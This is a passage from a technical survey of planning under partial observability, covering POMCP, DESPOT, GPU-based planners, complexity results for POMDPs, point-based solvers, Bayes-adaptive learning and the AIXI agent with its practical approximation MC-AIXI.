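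Walking across scores −7.4 after discounting, but POMCP called for rescue and scored −20. Its rollouts always called for rescue immediately, so each step forward seemed to lower the score unless a simulation happened to get all the way across. A program could have found the way across by trying every plan of up to ten actions, since there are fewer than 177,147 of them.

### DESPOT

POMCP draws fresh random numbers for every simulation. DESPOT, a planner by Ye and colleagues, instead samples a fixed set of K *scenarios* in advance, usually 500. Each scenario consists of a starting state and a list of random numbers that determine every later chance event. Within a scenario, any sequence of actions has exactly one outcome, so the planner can compare plans under the same random numbers.

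DESPOT puts all the scenarios into one tree and requires the same action wherever the agent's history is the same. In the tiger problem, an agent that has heard nothing must therefore take the same action whether the tiger is on the left or the right. Finding the best plan for each scenario separately and averaging the results would wrongly make listening seem pointless. Each scenario has a definite tiger position, so its best plan would open the other door at once and earn 10, and the average would also be 10.

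The tree includes every action, but only the observations that occur in at least one scenario. It has on the order of |A|ᴰ × K nodes, while the full tree has |A|ᴰ × |Z|ᴰ, where |Z| is the number of possible observations. DESPOT usually builds only part of this smaller tree. Its search, which solved the bridge problem, keeps an upper and a lower estimate of the value at each node and expands the tree where doing so could most reduce the gap between the two estimates at the root.

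A plan can fit 500 scenarios too closely and do badly on the rest. Ye and colleagues demonstrate this with a driver who starts four cells from a treasure worth between 101 and 150. A noisy sensor reports the treasure's value at every step. Each move has an even chance of wrecking the vehicle, which ends the trip with a penalty of 10. On average, the driver reaches the treasure only once in 16 attempts, so the best policy is to stay put.

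When the treasure had two possible values, DESPOT always stayed put, even without protection against overfitting. When it had 50, the sensor readings split the 500 scenarios into many small groups, and the planner decided to drive about half the time. In a group of ten scenarios, a single lucky trip makes the chance of success look like 10% when it is really about 6%, which is enough to make driving look worthwhile.

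DESPOT's protection is *regularisation*, which means maximising a plan's average return minus λ|π|, where |π| is the number of decision points in the plan and λ is a constant. DESPOT therefore chooses a larger plan only if its average return is high enough to offset the added penalty. Regularisation raised the average return from −6.06 to 0, the best possible, in the treasure problem, and from 270 to 318 in the Pac-Man game. It made little difference in RockSample, which has only three possible observations.

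Ye and colleagues also prove that a modest number of scenarios can be enough if some near-optimal plan is small. The number needed grows slightly faster than the size of that plan, but only logarithmically with the number of actions and observations.

With one second per move, DESPOT scored 18.64 on the largest RockSample grid and −8.45 in Laser Tag, while POMCP scored 12.23 and −19.58. Both planners used simple rules to finish their simulations, and POMCP's cruder rule probably explains part of the Laser Tag gap. DESPOT has also steered a self-driving golf cart among pedestrians in real time.

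### Planning on graphics processors

A graphics processor can run tens of thousands of simulations at once, but tree search is hard to run in parallel. In POMCP, each simulation chooses its actions using the results of earlier ones, so parallel simulations have to keep waiting for one another.

Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati (2025), in *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning*, avoid this by replacing the maximum over actions. Their planner, VOPP, starts from a *reference policy* π₀, a rough rule that gives a probability to each action, and subtracts a penalty for departing from it. The value of a belief then has a formula:

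V(b) = (1/η) log Σₐ π₀(a | b) exp(η Q(b, a))

Here Q(b, a) is the value of taking action a and then continuing with the penalty in force, and a larger η means a weaker penalty. The sum is an average over actions, so the planner can estimate it by sampling actions. The penalty distorts the values. With two actions worth 0 and 10 and a reference policy that chooses each with equal probability, the formula gives 9.65 at η = 2 and 7.17 at η = 0.2, rather than 10. VOPP reduces the distortion by repeatedly moving the reference policy towards the actions that do best.

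Hoerger and colleagues tested VOPP on a RockSample problem with two rovers, 20 rocks and 625 joint actions. They compared it with POMCP, DESPOT and HyP-DESPOT, a version of DESPOT that splits its work between a CPU and a GPU. The table gives average discounted returns over 200 runs.

| Planner | 0.01 seconds per move | 1 second per move |
|---|---|---|
| VOPP | 31.1 | 58.8 |
| HyP-DESPOT | 14.3 | 47.9 |
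| DESPOT | 10.4 | 20.9 |
| POMCP | −588.3 | 6.7 |

With 0.05 seconds, VOPP scored 50.0, which beats HyP-DESPOT's score with 1 second. DESPOT and POMCP ran only on the laptop's ordinary processor, so the gap between them and VOPP partly reflects the hardware. VOPP also ran on a version with 3,025 actions, where the available code for the other three crashed.

The speed may not carry over to every problem. *Vec-QMDP* (2026), a planner for self-driving cars, runs on ordinary processors because a graphics processor works fastest when all its threads follow the same instructions. If one simulated car brakes while another overtakes, the graphics processor has to run the two cases one after the other.

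### Longer horizons

*Think Fast and Far* (Liang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that online planners tend to do poorly when they have to look more than about 15 steps ahead. Its planner, ROP-RAS3, uses the same penalty idea as VOPP but plans with whole sequences of moves. A route-finder that ignores uncertainty produces these sequences in microseconds. Each sequence leads somewhere useful, such as the goal or a landmark where the robot can check its position. The tree search then chooses which sequences to use and in what order.

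In the hardest test of ROP-RAS3, a simulated robot arm with seven joints has to move cans aside to fetch one from the back of a shelf, without knowing exactly where the cans are. The state consists of 35 continuous numbers, and a run can last 3,000 steps. ROP-RAS3 succeeded in 70% of 30 runs, while a version of POMCP with the same route-finder succeeded in 10%. In a maze where a robot can find its position only near landmarks, the success rates were 90% for ROP-RAS3 and 0% for the POMCP version.

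These are long horizons for a planner that reasons about uncertainty, but much of the success depends on where the route-finder aims. In the best version, it aims for the goal when the robot is fairly sure of the state and for informative places when it isn't. When Liang and colleagues ignored the belief in making this choice, success on the shelf task fell to 23%, even with three times as many simulations. In the maze, aiming at random points cut success to 13%. The designers therefore supplied much of the knowledge about when information is useful, which a planner with unlimited time would have computed. The shelf task also took about nine seconds of planning per decision, which is too slow for a robot that has to react quickly.

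### Continuous observations

POMCP has trouble with sensors that return real numbers. No two simulated readings are exactly the same, so every simulation opens a new branch, and each branch holds a single particle. The planner then treats the state as known and assigns no value to further information, which is the same mistake QMDP makes.

VOPP deals with this by choosing a fixed set of sample observations before it starts, and does the same for continuous actions. This works only if the samples cover what matters. Other planners add branches slowly as the number of visits grows. Kong and Indelman (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, use this method and assign each new observation to the nearest existing branch once the number of branches reaches a limit. In their experiment the limit was 8 times the square root of the number of visits, or 800 branches after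 10,000 visits.

Kong and Indelman also prove the first bound of its kind on how far such a planner's estimate can be from the true value after a given number of simulations. Part of the error comes from using too few simulations, and shrinks at best in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. The rest comes from grouping readings together, and shrinks slowly when each reading consists of many numbers.

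The bound is still too loose to be very useful in practice. In a test with a robot that moves along a line and plans three steps ahead, 5,000 simulations put the estimate within about 2.0 of the true value with 90% confidence, but the true value had to lie between 0 and about 2.9 anyway. The planner's average return was 6.04, about the same as the 6.09 of an existing planner without the guarantee.

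### What the samples leave out

POMCP's belief can lose the true state altogether. After each real observation, the new belief consists of the simulated states that produced the same observation. If that observation had a probability of 1 in 1,000, then 10,000 simulations leave only about ten states. The planner can copy them, but copying adds no new guesses about anything that doesn't change, such as the ships' positions in Battleship. If all the guesses are wrong, later evidence can't restore the right one.

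Silver and Veness dealt with this by adding altered copies. In Battleship, they swapped or moved ships and kept only legal arrangements. Someone has to invent suitable alterations for each new problem.

Planners that rely on random scenarios can also miss rare disasters. Suppose a shortcut has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrecking a robot, which gives a reward of −10,000, and the safe route gives 5 less than a shortcut without a wreck. Wrecks lower the shortcut's average reward by 10, so the robot should take the safe route. But there is a 61% chance that 500 random scenarios contain no wreck, and the planner will then choose the shortcut. Regularisation doesn't help, because it penalises complicated plans and the shortcut may be the simpler one. Running more simulations makes a wreck more likely to show up, but few of them reach any one branch late in the tree, so the planner can still miss dangers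 there.

All these planners also depend on their simulator. POMCP doesn't need explicit probabilities, only a program that produces plausible next states, observations and rewards. This makes it easy to apply, but it is proven to converge only to the best plan for the simulated world, which may not be the best plan for the real one. *VOiLA* (2026) combines fast parallel planning with learned diffusion models, a kind of generative neural network, and these can also be wrong.

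More simulations can't correct such an error. Suppose growls indicate the tiger's location correctly 85% of the time in the simulator but only 65% of the time in reality. An agent that opens a door after two agreeing growls then expects to gain 6.7 but loses 14.7 on average. Extra simulations would only bring its estimate closer to 6.7.

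## How hard is it to find the best policy?

Sampled lookahead finds a good next action for the agent's current belief, while exact methods find the best action for every possible belief before the agent starts. Exact methods solve the tiger problem easily but fail on problems not much larger. Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, gives reasons to think that no general method can avoid this.

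### Plans as vectors

A *conditional plan* specifies an action to take now and what to do after each possible observation. For example, an agent might listen, then open the right door if the growl comes from the left and listen again otherwise. The plan has an expected return α(s) from each state s, and the list of these returns is its *alpha vector*. An agent with belief b that follows the plan expects a return of Σₛ b(s) α(s).

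With one step left, the tiger problem has three plans:

| Plan | Return if the tiger is on the left | Return if it is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Listen | −1 | −1 |
| Open the left door | −100 | 10 |
| Open the right door | 10 | −100 |

On a graph with the probability that the tiger is on the left along the bottom, each plan is a straight line. The value of a belief is the height of the highest line at that point:

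V(b) = max over α of Σₛ b(s) α(s)

Listening is the best action for beliefs in the middle and opening a door is best at either end, which is why the graph of V(b) is bowl-shaped. Sondik proved that a finite set of vectors is enough to represent V(b) for any finite number of steps, so a program never has to list the infinitely many beliefs.

*Exact value iteration* builds the vectors for one more step from the vectors it already has. It considers every action a and every way of choosing an old vector αₒ to follow each observation o. Each combination gives a new vector:

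α′(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) O(s′, a, o) αₒ(s′)

For the plan quoted above, with no discounting, the two entries are:

- Tiger on the left: −1 + 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−1) = 7.35
- Tiger on the right: −1 + 0.15 × (−100) + 0.85 × (−1) = −16.85

If there are |Γ| old vectors, |A| actions and |Z| observations, there are |A| × |Γ|^|Z| new vectors. The tiger problem has 3 vectors with one step left, 27 with two, 2,187 with three and 14,348,907 with four. With ten steps left, it would have about 10⁴⁸⁸.

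Most of these vectors are useless because, at every belief, some other vector is at least as good. Five of the 27 two-step vectors are enough to draw the whole graph. An algorithm can test whether a vector is useful by solving a linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints) to look for a belief where the vector beats all the others. *Planning with Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang and Lee, 1998) improved a method called incremental pruning, which adds one observation at a time and discards useless vectors along the way. But Hauskrecht notes that finding all the useful vectors is intractable in general.

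*Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2006) put the practical limit for exact solutions at a few dozen states, although robots could already update a belief over a million states in real time.

### What researchers have proved

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and in PSPACE if an algorithm can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The hardest problems in a class are *complete* for it, and a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would give polynomial-time algorithms for the whole class. Most researchers believe NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems have no such algorithms, but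 nobody has proved it.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning over a limited number of steps is in P when the agent sees the state and PSPACE-complete when it sees only part of it. So probably no exact POMDP solver is fast on every problem. Even writing down the policy can be impractical, because a policy that responds to every sequence of observations needs more than a billion entries for 30 steps with only two possible observations at each step.

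Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that the problem is *undecidable* when there is no limit on the number of steps, meaning that no algorithm can always tell whether some policy achieves a given expected return. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) notes that the problem remains undecidable even with discounting.

Undecidability matters less in practice when rewards are discounted, because the distant future hardly counts. In the tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.75, everything after the fortieth step can change the return by at most about 0.004. Given enough time, an algorithm can therefore get as close to the best value as its designer likes, but it can't always determine whether the best value is exactly at the threshold or slightly below it.

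Without discounting, there may be no such cut-off. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (Bork, Katoen and Quatmann, 2022) gives a three-state example in which an agent that prepares for n steps before acting earns 1 − (1/2)ⁿ on average, so another step of preparation always helps a little.

A good policy is not, in general, easier to find than the best one. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within any fixed percentage of the best value unless P = PSPACE. For policies that use only the latest observation, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding one at least as good as the average unless P = NP.

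### Dinner for an unknown guest

In one of their proofs, Lusena and colleagues turn a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a POMDP. A story about a cook can illustrate the same idea.

The cook prepares dinner for one guest, chosen at random from a list of ten. Each guest has three wishes, such as "with garlic" or "no nuts", and is content if dinner meets at least one of them. The cook decides on the ingredients one at a time, without ever learning who the guest is.

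If the cook knew who was coming, the task would be trivial, because granting one of that guest's wishes is enough. A cook who doesn't know has to choose one menu for whoever comes, and is certain to succeed only if that menu satisfies all ten guests. Deciding whether such a menu exists is the 3SAT problem, which is NP-complete. A planner that could quickly solve every problem of this kind could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

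To show that approximation is hard too, Lusena and colleagues repeat the puzzle many times. Suppose the cook has to serve 100 dinners, each to a new random guest, and earns 1 only if every guest is content. The best policy earns 1 if a perfect menu exists. Otherwise, each dinner fails with a probability of at least 1 in 10, so the best policy earns at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, on average. Even a very rough estimate of the best value would therefore be enough to tell whether a perfect menu exists.

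So far the cook has had nothing to observe. For the PSPACE result, suppose that every second ingredient is picked at random and the cook sees which one it is. The cook now needs a good response to every possible sequence of random picks, and there are exponentially many.

### Keeping only the beliefs that matter

An agent that starts from a known belief will never hold most of the others. *Point-based* solvers use this fact. They keep a limited set of beliefs and one vector for each, instead of every vector that might be useful somewhere. Pineau and colleagues developed one called point-based value iteration, or PBVI, which works as follows:

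1. Start with the agent's initial belief.
2. For each belief in the set and each action, pick the old vector that gives the highest value after each observation, and combine these into a new vector. Keep only the vector for the best action.
3. Repeat step 2 until the values settle.
4. Simulate one step from each belief, add the new beliefs that should reduce the error most, and return to step 2.

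There are never more vectors than beliefs, so each round of step 2 takes polynomial time. In the tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.75, the best policy reaches only five beliefs: 0.5, plus 0.85 and 0.970 for each side. A solver that keeps only these five finds the exact value of 1.93.

Pineau and colleagues also prove that PBVI's error is at most

(R_max − R_min) δ / (1 − γ)²

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards and δ is the largest distance from any belief the agent can reach to the nearest one in the set. To guarantee an error of at most 1 in the tiger problem by spreading beliefs evenly, a solver would need about 1,760 of them. The choice of beliefs matters far more in larger problems. Random beliefs worked reasonably well with fewer than 20 states but poorly with 100 or more.

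In tests on three standard mazes with up to 92 states, PBVI found better policies than QMDP within seconds. Incremental pruning could look only a few steps ahead in a reasonable time, and its policies were worse than PBVI's. PBVI also handled Tag, a problem with 870 states in which a robot chases a moving person. Although PBVI's error bound shrinks as the set of beliefs grows, its policies did not improve steadily and can temporarily get worse.

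Later solvers choose their beliefs more carefully. SARSOP, the planner that solved the smaller rover problems in advance, concentrates on beliefs that an agent would reach by following a nearly optimal policy. Its success is consistent with the hardness results. In the worst case, the number of reachable beliefs grows exponentially with the number of steps, and a point-based solver may then need exponentially many of them. Hsu and others proved in 2007 that approximate planning is efficient when a small set of beliefs lies close to every belief the agent can reach.

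### When is planning easier?

If the agent knows where it starts and its actions have fully predictable effects, it always knows the state and needs no observations. Other restrictions help less than one might expect. Bovy and colleagues bring together old and new results for exact planning over a limited number of steps:

| What the agent sees | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The true state | In P |
| Nothing | NP-complete |
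| At each step, either the true state or nothing | NP-complete |
| Part of the state, with no randomness except in where it starts | NP-complete |
| The true state half the time, and an ordinary partial observation otherwise | PSPACE-complete |
| Ordinary partial observations | PSPACE-complete |

Seeing the true state half the time doesn't make the problem easier to solve exactly, because an exact solution must be perfect in every case, including the one where the agent never sees the state. Over 20 steps, the probability of that case is less than one in a million. An agent that accepts a small loss can ignore it, so results about approximate planning are more useful.

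Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, assume that every observation is at least somewhat informative. Let Ob be the probabilities of the possible observations when the agent's belief is b. A POMDP is *γ-observable* (this γ is not the discount factor) if, for every two beliefs b and b′,

‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. In other words, beliefs that are far apart must predict clearly different observations. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2. Work on learning often uses a similar condition called *weakly revealing*.

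Under this condition, Golowich and colleagues prove that the effect of the agent's initial belief shrinks exponentially fast. If one agent starts with the correct belief and another starts by treating all S states as equally likely, the expected difference between their beliefs after t steps is at most (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ S. The agent can therefore do nearly as well using only a short window of recent actions and observations as it can using its whole history.

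The resulting algorithm takes *quasipolynomial* time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size 1,000, a typical quasipolynomial is about 10³⁰ and a typical exponential about 10³⁰¹. Golowich and colleagues also show that no algorithm can be much faster, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of 3SAT.

Golowich and colleagues prove that planning can still be hard when every two states give different observations on average. Two different beliefs about the state can still lead an agent to expect the same observations. Suppose a sensor picks one of two switches at random and reports which one it picked and whether it is on. Any two settings of the switches give different readings on average. But an agent that believes the switches match, and has no idea whether both are on or both off, expects the same readings as one that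 believes they differ and has no idea which is on.

### Decodable states

A newer condition, decodability, covers more problems than observability. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, call a POMDP *ρ-decodable* if some rule for guessing the state from a single observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. They prove that every observable POMDP is also decodable, and give an approximate planner that takes quasipolynomial time for any fixed ρ.

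The household robot's problem can be decodable without being observable. A clean living room and a messy one look the same from the kitchen, so the problem isn't observable for any γ above 0. But the robot can guess right half the time by tossing a coin, so the problem can still be decodable with ρ = 1/2.

The planner adds a guess about the state to every observation. Over a long enough run of steps, at least one guess is almost certainly right. If the agent knew which one, it could start from that state and ignore everything earlier. Since it doesn't, it keeps a probability for each possible number of steps since the last correct guess, along with its recent actions, observations and guesses. Its belief may still depend on the distant past, but these probabilities summarise the relevant information from it.

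Decodability is also easier to check, because a linear program finds the best ρ in polynomial time, while finding the best γ is NP-hard. ChatGPT suggested the main proof strategy for one case, and Dobson and colleagues simplified the strategy and extended it to all decodable POMDPs.

These results describe how the work grows, but the algorithms are far from practical. With ρ = 1/2, 100 steps and an allowed error of 1 in a total reward of up to 100, Dobson and colleagues' formula requires a record of the last 43 steps. Even with two states, two actions and two observations, there are about 10³⁹ possible records.

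The conditions also exclude many problems that people care about. If the robot can't see nine rooms, each of which may be clean or messy, 512 states look the same and ρ is at most 1/512. Battleship has about 10¹⁸ possible states and a shot reveals only a hit or a miss, so ρ is practically zero. The planner's running time grows exponentially with 1/ρ, so the guarantee is useless for Battleship, although POMCP plays the game well.

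A third approach restricts how the agent can become uncertain. In a *posterior-deterministic* POMDP, an agent that once knows the state can always work out the next one from its action and observation. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) proves that, for these POMDPs, an algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a goal to any desired precision, which is impossible for POMDPs in general. But the algorithm takes triply exponential time, so the result mainly shows that approximation is possible in principle.

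Designers can also limit the size of the policy. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best policy with a short description is complete for NP^PP, a class that lies between NP and PSPACE. This problem is probably easier than the general one, but still hard.

### What this means for real agents

A hardness result means that no fast algorithm works on every problem, assuming the usual beliefs about P, NP and PSPACE are correct. Particular problems may still be easy. Lusena and colleagues make this point, and add that existing algorithms will be both fast and close to optimal on many problems. They advise developers to stop looking for a general algorithm that guarantees both.

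Better engineering can't remove this limit. It applies to learned policies and hand-written planners, even on faster processors. Finding the best policy is harder still when several agents share a reward but each sees something different.

However, a solver can often show that its policy for a particular problem is good. Some planners compute lower and upper bounds on the best value, and if the bounds are close, the policy must be nearly optimal. Bork and colleagues did this for undiscounted problems, where the general question is undecidable. Their program handled POMDPs with tens of thousands of states, and its lower bounds were mostly less than 10% off.

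The designer may also be able to change the problem. Golowich and colleagues point out that how the world responds to actions is often fixed, but people can add or improve sensors. Cameras in the nine unseen rooms could help the household robot more than a much faster planner would.

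## How can an agent plan in a world whose rules it has to learn?

Every planner so far has started with a model of its world, either a list of probabilities or a simulator. Often nobody has such a model. A new robot's gripper might drop one glass in fifty or one in three, and the robot can find out only by picking up glasses. For now, assume the robot at least receives a reward number after every step.

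An agent can treat the unknown probabilities as part of the state and plan as before. *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011) proposes this method. It argues that a common approach in reinforcement learning, acting at random some of the time, isn't focused on what the agent needs to learn.

### Adding the rules to the state

Suppose the two drop rates are equally likely. The reward is 1 for putting a glass away, −5 for dropping it, and 0 for leaving it on the counter. A good gripper then earns 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 5 = 0.88 per glass on average, and a bad one loses 1. The average of the two is −0.06, so a robot with only one glass should leave it on the counter.

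With two glasses, the robot should pick up the first. If it succeeds, which has a probability of 0.823, it becomes 59.5% sure that the gripper is good, and picking up the second glass is worth 0.119. If it drops the first glass, it leaves the second. Trying is therefore worth

−0.06 + 0.823 × 0.119 = 0.04

The robot accepts an expected loss on the first glass because of what it will learn. This is another example of the value of information, and the robot needs no separate rule for exploring. With ten glasses, even the simple policy of stopping at the first drop earns 2.55 on average.

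Usually there are more than two possibilities. The general method keeps a count φ(s, a, s′) of how often action a in state s has led to state s′. The counts start with some imaginary observations, which express what the agent believed beforehand (its *prior*). The estimated probability is then

Pr(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a, s′) / Σ φ(s, a, s″)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s″. If the robot starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary drop, it puts the drop rate at 1/2. After ten real glasses without a drop, its estimate is 1/12.

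The physical state and the counts together form a *hyperstate*. The next hyperstate depends only on the current one and the action, so the result is an ordinary MDP with known probabilities, called a *Bayes-adaptive MDP*. The idea goes back to Richard Bellman's work on adaptive control in 1961. An agent that solves this MDP makes the best trade-off between learning the rules and collecting reward, given its prior. But the counts can grow without limit, so there are infinitely many hyperstates, and the number an agent can reach grows exponentially with the horizon.

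### When the state is hidden too

An agent that can't see the state can't keep these counts reliably, because it doesn't know which transitions took place. *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs* (Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau, 2007) solves this by treating the counts as part of the hidden state. The agent keeps a belief over combinations of a state, transition counts and observation counts. Each possible sequence of past states produces one combination, and with ten states there can be 10²⁰ sequences after 20 steps.

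In the tiger problem, for example, the agent may not know how accurate its hearing is. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018), in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, gave an agent a prior of five correct growls and three wrong ones, which puts the accuracy at 62.5% when it is really 85%. The agent can correct this without finding out where the tiger was, because two growls in a row agree 74.5% of the time if its hearing is 85% accurate, but only 53.1% of the time if it is 62.5% accurate.

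However, growls that are right only 15% of the time also agree 74.5% of the time. Ross and colleagues note that an agent may never identify the true model if several fit the data equally well. They add that any of these models is good enough for predicting observations. But it may not be good enough for choosing actions, since an agent that wrongly settled on 15% would open the tiger's door. To prevent this, the prior has to rule out the 15% model, or the agent has to learn from its rewards as well. Finding treasure once after two agreeing growls would make the agent 97% sure that its hearing is 85% accurate and not 15%.

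Katt and colleagues' planner, BA-POMCP, runs POMCP on this enlarged problem. Each particle is now a state with a full set of counts, and copying the counts for every simulation is slow. In one of their tests, an agent looks after a computer network and can't see which machines have failed. With six computers, there are 64 states, 13 actions and 3 observations, so each particle holds 55,744 counts.

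To avoid the copying, the planner can draw one complete set of probabilities at the start of each simulation and use it throughout. Katt and colleagues prove that this method gives the same values in the limit. With two further shortcuts, the planner could run 1,000 simulations in under five seconds on problems with up to 5 million counts. Without the shortcuts, the same number of simulations took more than four seconds with only about 200,000 counts.

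In the tiger problem, the agent's return rose over 100 episodes as it learned how well it could hear. In a problem with six computers, the fastest version reached an average return of about −190 with less than three seconds of planning per action, while an older lookahead planner could not solve it. But the agent started that test with accurate counts, so the result is evidence of its planning speed only. Learning all 55,744 counts from experience would take a very long time, because the agent cannot use what it learns about one state to predict what happens in another.

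### AIXI

A Bayes-adaptive agent still needs a list of the possible states. Marcus Hutter proposed an agent in 2000 that doesn't. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes this agent, *AIXI*, which assumes only that some computer program could produce its world's responses. At step t, with a lifetime of m steps, it chooses

aₜ = arg max over aₜ of Σₓₜ … max over aₘ of Σₓₘ [rₜ + … + rₘ] × Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

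The first part is expectimax over the percepts x, up to the end of the agent's life. The agent learns through the last sum, which covers every program q that prints exactly the percepts x₁ to xₘ when given the actions a₁ to aₘ. The programs run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so each extra bit halves the program's weight.

Suppose an agent has pressed a button 50 times and a light has come on each time. One program that fits this history turns the light on at every press. Another also fits, but it is 20 bits longer and stops turning the light on at the fifty-first press. The longer program has only about a millionth of the shorter one's weight, so the agent expects the light to come on again. If it doesn't, the agent immediately rules out the shorter program. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes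 AIXI's learning as this kind of elimination.

There is an equivalent form for worlds that involve chance. AIXI predicts with a mixture ξ of all computable environments ρ, each with weight 2^(−K(ρ)), where K(ρ) is the length of the shortest program that computes ρ. If μ is the true environment, the prediction errors satisfy

Σₖ E[ Σₓ (μ(x | history, aₖ) − ξ(x | history, aₖ))² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2

where k runs over all steps, x over the possible next percepts, and E is the average over histories in the true environment. So the *total* squared error stays below a fixed number however long the agent runs. If the shortest description of the world takes 1,000 bits, the total is at most 693. The agent can then expect no more than about 69,300 steps with a squared error of 0.01 or more.

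The proof uses the fact that the true environment is one of the mixture's components, so the mixture gives every history at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that the true environment gives it. The logarithm of the true probability divided by the mixture's probability is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2, and a standard inequality bounds the total squared error by the average of that logarithm.

The bound covers only predictions about actions the agent takes. For example, an agent that never opens the left-hand cupboard can predict everything it sees and still not know what is inside.

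### A version that runs

Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation of AIXI in 2010. Their agent, *MC-AIXI*, replaces each half of the equation with something a computer can handle. It plans with a tree search much like POMCP's, but generates the percepts from a learned model instead of a simulator supplied by a designer. It learns that model using *prediction suffix trees* in place of the set of all programs.

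The agent writes its whole history as a string of bits. A prediction suffix tree uses the last few bits to assign a probability to the next bit. For example, a tree might have one prediction for when the last bit was 1 and two for when it was 0, depending on the bit before that. If *a* zeros and *b* ones have followed the same context, the tree estimates the probability that the next bit is 1 as (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1), so three ones and one zero give 0.7.

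The agent averages over all trees up to a maximum depth rather than picking one, and it gives smaller trees more weight, as in AIXI. There are 26 trees with a depth of up to 3 and 458,330 with a depth of up to 5, and MC-AIXI often used a depth of 96. *Context tree weighting* makes this average feasible to compute. At every node, it gives equal weight to stopping and using that node's own counts, or splitting and relying on the two branches below. Combining these from the bottom up gives the exact average over all the trees, and the work for each new bit grows only in proportion to the depth.

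Veness and colleagues tested MC-AIXI on nine problems without telling it the rules. The problems were the row of four cells, a maze with cheese, the tiger problem, a harder tiger problem, a 4 × 4 grid, tic-tac-toe, rock-paper-scissors against a slightly predictable opponent, a three-card form of poker, and Pac-Man with limited sight. In the harder tiger problem, the agent starts in a chair, can hear the tiger only while sitting, and must stand up before it can open a door.

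The table shows how much experience and search the agent needed to play nearly optimally on some of these problems. The last column shows its score when simple rollouts replaced the tree search.

| Problem | Steps of experience | Search time per move | Average reward per step | With rollouts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
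| Harder tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Three-card poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

An agent that knows the rules of the tiger problem, and listens until it has heard two more growls from one door than from the other, earns about 1.08 per step in the long run. MC-AIXI was therefore playing as well as possible, with a little luck, but it needed 25,000 steps to learn a game whose rules fit in a paragraph. The tree search made little difference on most problems, with the clear exception of the harder tiger problem. Veness and colleagues suggest that learning an accurate model mattered more than planning many steps ahead.

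The researchers compared MC-AIXI with two earlier learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every problem except Pac-Man. U-Tree uses statistical tests to decide which parts of the history are worth distinguishing, and Active-LZ builds on a file-compression method. MC-AIXI did at least as well as both. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and couldn't attempt tic-tac-toe because it would have had to list every possible percept at each step. U-Tree did well on most problems but was too slow for long runs. The comparison with U-Tree is less certain because there was no public version, so the researchers had to write and tune their own.

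The Pac-Man game has about 10⁶⁰ states. MC-AIXI learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. It planned only four moves ahead, and its 96-bit contexts covered fewer than four past moves because each move took up 26 bits of history. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect such a model to handle images or sound.

Veness and colleagues also had to make MC-AIXI act at random some of the time so that it would explore enough. In theory, AIXI explores whenever it expects the information to increase its total reward over its remaining lifetime. MC-AIXI could look only a few steps ahead, so it missed any benefit that came later. In the tiger problem, 99% of its first moves were random, and about 36% still were after 10,000 steps. The agent thus relied heavily on random exploration, which the Bayesian approach was supposed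 to replace. Veness and colleagues switched off the random moves when they measured its performance.

### Objections to AIXI

No program can compute AIXI, so Hutter proposed a bounded version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps at a time. It is at least as good, in a precise sense, as any other agent within those limits. But its computation time grows as t × 2^l, which is about 10³⁰ × t when l = 100.

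Veness and colleagues defend AIXI as a definition of ideal behaviour rather than a design. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) compares it to thermodynamics, which sets limits for engines without explaining how to build a modern one. This defence is fair, but it doesn't establish how much AIXI has in common with agents that fall far short of it.

AIXI's incomputability is also a conceptual problem, because AIXI considers only computable worlds and a world that contains AIXI isn't computable. AIXI therefore can't represent itself as part of its surroundings or reason correctly about another agent like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of their world and share it with others.

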